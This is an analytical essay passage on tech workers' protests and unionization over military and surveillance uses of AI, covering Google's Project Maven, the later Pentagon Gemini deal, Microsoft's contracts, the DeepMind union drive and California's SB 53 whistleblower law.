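The recount shows, at most, that workers make these claims. It does not establish whether the claims justify giving workers power, and the answer differs for each claim.

Subjection draws on the democratic idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It supports the couriers' case well, but it also applies to people outside the company. A pedestrian whom a hurried courier might hit has a stake in the delivery software, and civilians in a war zone have more at stake in a weapon than the engineers who build it. Helping to make a product is a good reason to let someone refuse to work on it, but a weaker reason to let that person stop willing colleagues. Proximate knowledge is a reason to consult workers about what a system will do. It is less useful for deciding what is fair, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define harms as arising from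 disagreements about what is fair.

Another objection concerns democratic legitimacy. Nobody elected the employees who sign open letters, and they may not speak for their colleagues, let alone the public. In February 2019, 290 Microsoft employees signed a letter against a $479 million contract with the US Army. They were about 0.2% of the company's more than 130,000 staff. Others may have agreed but kept quiet, or they may have supported the contract, and we can't tell which from the number of signatures. Voters also can't remove a group of engineers the way they can remove a government whose defense policy they dislike. On this view, elected governments should decide how the military uses AI.

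The objection is strongest for military work. It is much weaker against Uber's drivers, because elected legislators had passed the law the drivers asked judges to enforce, and no voter had approved Uber's fraud software.

Even in the military cases, workers can claim a right to be heard without claiming a right to decide alone. The employees who opposed JEDI were asking Microsoft's managers, who were also unelected, not to bid. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, and a private company has no democratic duty to compete for every government contract. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mostly defend the modest claim to be heard, since they want workers to contribute their perspective and outside arbitrators to help settle disputes. Their use of the word "jurisdiction" is confusing because it suggests a right to make the decision.

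This reply works better for letters than for refusals. In June 2018, nine influential engineers at Google refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. If Google could not easily replace them, their refusal was close to a veto, whatever they intended. The refusal still seems defensible, since the alternative is to make people build military technology against their conscience. But that defense rests on freedom of conscience, and it would also apply to an engineer who had no special knowledge of the system and would never be harmed by it.

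## Do workers' protests change what AI companies do?

Workers' best-known success was over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone video. Google gave up the work after its employees protested in 2018. Eight years later, it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon despite similar objections, which suggests that such successes may not last.

### Project Maven

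The employees' letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public in April 2018. The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. The New York Times counted about 3,100 signers at that point, but people kept signing, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give 5,000 for May. Several employees also resigned.

At the start of June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. About a week later, Pichai published AI principles. Google promised to keep its AI out of weapons, and out of surveillance that broke widely accepted international standards, but it did not rule out other military work. The protesters got much of what they wanted, though Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it.

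The nine engineers who refused to build the "air gap" that summer had a shorter-lived success. An air gap physically separates computers from other networks, and customers with very sensitive data often require one. Google postponed the feature but later built and sold an air-gapped version of its cloud.

There is fairly good evidence that the protests influenced Google's decision on Maven. Gizmodo reported in June 2018 that Greene had told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the protests had much less effect on the Pentagon, which carried on with Maven using other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir.

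Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude from the case that protests can make managers worry about a company's legitimacy, and that managers may respond by writing down principles, setting up formal reviews and hiring more ethicists. These steps can improve accountability, but without wider organizational change they leave oversight inside the company, as at Google, where the managers who had written the weapons pledge could also remove it.

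### The pledge goes and the Pentagon returns

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Gemini, defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel*, some DeepMind staff were unhappy about losing the pledge and were already trying to unionize.

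In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The terms, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, state that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

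Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that about 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to block the deal. The total later reached about a thousand, far fewer than signed the Maven letter. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal or even the letter.

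Some workers resigned. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, first campaigned against Google's cloud sales to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, then tried to stop the Pentagon agreement. Turner describes how the campaign failed in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori, who objected to what her employer was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries, with the many AI researchers who have resigned because they fear that AI might turn against humanity.

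One likely reason the protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026 is that giving in had become riskier for Google. Leaving Maven had meant losing one contract. Since then, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted terms similar to Google's. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products, so Google's managers could see what might happen if they refused too.

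The technology had also changed. The Next Web (2026) points out that the 2018 dispute was about a single program, while the new one concerned Google's whole range of AI. An engineer could refuse to work on Maven and still do other work at Google, but avoiding military work on Gemini is much harder when the Pentagon is buying the same general-purpose model as everyone else.

OpenAI's experience suggests that pressure can still have some effect. Its own Pentagon deal provoked dissent among staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. We can't tell how much of this was due to employees, because customers were leaving at the same time.

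### Who gets the credit at Microsoft?

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan suggest that the Microsoft employees' email of June 2020 was a partial success. They write that Microsoft ignored the employees' demand to drop its contract with the Seattle police but banned police use of its facial recognition software the following month.

The date is wrong, and "banned" is too strong. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the policy on 11 June, the same month as the email. He said Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not start until Congress passed a law regulating it. The company did not give up the Seattle contract.

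Microsoft also faced plenty of other pressure. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd had spread across the country. IBM had said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause in police use of its software on 10 June. For two years, researchers had been publishing evidence that such systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. The email may have helped, but Microsoft might well have made the same announcement without it.

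A later case makes it easier to separate the influences. Current and former Microsoft employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned since 2024 against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a new review, and in September it cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. Smith told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and thanked the newspaper.

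This order of events suggests that the press reports mattered more than the protests. Microsoft made the decision within seven weeks of the first new reports, after a year of protest had failed to produce it. It also fired several protesters that summer, including people who had occupied Smith's office, and kept other business with the Israeli military. But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some of the press's apparent influence may belong to individual workers. Their leaks would not appear in an archive of collective action.

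### Risk, retaliation and what activists think works

Abdalla argues that successes like Maven have become rarer because companies have adapted. Reported actions at Google and Microsoft fell after their late-2010s peak, although newspapers may have covered fewer of them. Companies have retaliated more, and have put clauses in contracts that prevent them from cancelling because of pressure from workers, even if managers agree with the protesters.

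Retaliation against workers who protest is an old problem. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mention Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who organized a large walkout at Google in 2018 and said the company punished them for it. In 2024, Google fired 50 people over protests against its contract with Israel's government, according to one of the news reports Abdalla cites. Google also made organizing harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

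Abdalla also asked activists at the two companies which tactics they thought worked. The activists saw 37 kinds of action in groups of four and chose the ones with the most and the least impact in each group, then did the same for risk. They generally rated riskier actions as more effective, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Among forms of protest, they rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests highest for both impact and risk. They thought leaking had a high impact, and that resigning in protest achieved much more than resigning quietly and was only a little riskier.

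Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and their ratings were impressions rather than measurements of outcomes. They ranked legal action near the bottom for impact, though Uber's drivers got a court to overrule the company. Software engineers objecting to a lawful contract may well be right that a lawsuit would not help them, but the drivers had a specific data protection claim.

Interviews give a better idea of how the risks affect a campaign. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organizers at 28 American workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff and a few gig workers. Some people began organizing because colleagues had been laid off, while others stopped because they feared they would be next. One company shut its internal chat system for several weeks after learning of union activity. At another, managers offered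 everybody money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved.

The law often did little to deter employers. Some organizers won back pay after unfair dismissals, but one thought the penalty was trivial compared with the company's annual income. Foreign workers had another reason to keep quiet, since losing a job could mean losing the right to stay in the country.

Sum and colleagues recruited people who were already organizing, so their interviews can't show how many others gave up or never started. The interviews do fill one gap in the chapter's table, where trainers acting alone never claim control over the product of their labor. One data worker, who had discovered that data they had labeled might have helped train weapons systems, said, "I should be allowed to take my data back," but had no obvious way to enforce that claim.

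### Does scarce talent still give workers power?

In 2020, Belfield attributed workers' influence largely to their scarcity and warned that this scarcity might not last. That explanation now looks much weaker for ordinary software engineers. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and companies have been cutting staff while spending heavily on AI. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced their leverage. Sum and colleagues interviewed a data analyst who had gone from interesting work to labeling data for systems intended to automate that work.

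The most skilled AI workers are probably still scarce. A lab can use AI to replace a lot of programming and still depend on a fairly small number of people who know how to improve its best model. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind's management has been reluctant to push too hard against the union drive there. The report is based on an interview with two anonymous supporters of the union, so it may be optimistic. But if it is right, managers still worry about upsetting these employees.

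Managers have always had more to fear from protests than having to replace workers, because even an engineer who is easy to replace can embarrass the company. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who thought that employees' leverage had always come from pointing out a problem and making a project too much trouble to continue. Embarrassment gives employees less leverage when all but one of the company's major competitors have signed the same kind of contract.

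Pressure on jobs also gives people a new reason to organize. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reported that more than 4,500 Google workers demanded protection from layoffs in July 2026. That is over four times the number who had signed the letter against the Pentagon deal. Some employees may have found a petition about layoffs safer to sign, but the difference suggests job security can bring in many people who will not join a protest about weapons.

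### From protest to union

The DeepMind campaign began with the military contracts. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its members at the lab had backed a bid for recognition. The rest of DeepMind's staff did not take part in that vote, and Google stressed that nobody had yet voted to unionize. The members wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The union said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

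Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that rules on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on an article in WIRED. They asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, the result of which would be binding on Google. A union official said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both opponents and supporters of the union. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December. Steinhorn put the number of eligible staff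 at about 1,200.

This sequence resembles the finding by Tan and colleagues that ethical protest at a company tends to precede labor activism there. They trace the ethical protests to tech workers' professional interest in socially useful work. Their regressions are better evidence than a single case, but a common cause could still explain part of the link. For example, new managers might provoke both kinds of protest by taking on military contracts and laying off workers.

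The two kinds can also be hard to separate, as at DeepMind, where staff are using a labor union to pursue ethical demands. This may limit what they win. Alliance News quotes Google as declining to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", the subjects that compulsory union recognition covers in British law. If the staff won the ballot, Google would therefore still not have to negotiate over weapons or an ethics body. But the staff would have an organization that could keep pressing for both, which the signers of the Maven letter did not have when Google dropped the pledge.

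### Outside arbitrators and California's whistleblower law

The demand for an independent ethics body resembles the chapter's main institutional proposal. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite research on building channels for dissent into the design, training and deployment of AI systems. They argue that these channels cannot work properly under one institution's control, because the institution will put its own goals ahead of society's. They say outside arbitrators should set the terms and enforce what the parties agree. Workers turn to collective action when there are no such arbitrators.

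Google's deleted pledge supports Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's diagnosis, but their proposal is rather thin because they do not say who would appoint the arbitrators or what standard the arbitrators would apply. An arbitrator can decide whether Google has broken a promise about weapons, but whether Google should make weapons at all is a political question, and it is not obvious why an arbitrator should answer it.

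California took a more limited approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The act bars companies that train the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates, and pass reports on to their directors and officers.

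The law gives workers somewhere outside the company to take a complaint, an option the chapter's model lacks. But the attorney general doesn't arbitrate between staff and managers, and the company still runs the internal channel. Nor does the law protect people who go to the press or publish an open letter. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepMind staff in London were complaining about legal terms that stop them from speaking publicly about AI.

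SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These include some people the chapter would call ethicists and a few it would call designers. The protections don't cover most programmers, or contractors, who include most of the chapter's trainers. Other California law protects employees in general when they report something illegal, but many of the harms in the chapter are legal.

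The act also covers only a narrow range of dangers. An employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to think it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unfair pay algorithm would not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer worried about what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini could not rely on the act. The data worker who wanted to take back the labels that may have trained a weapon could not rely on it either.
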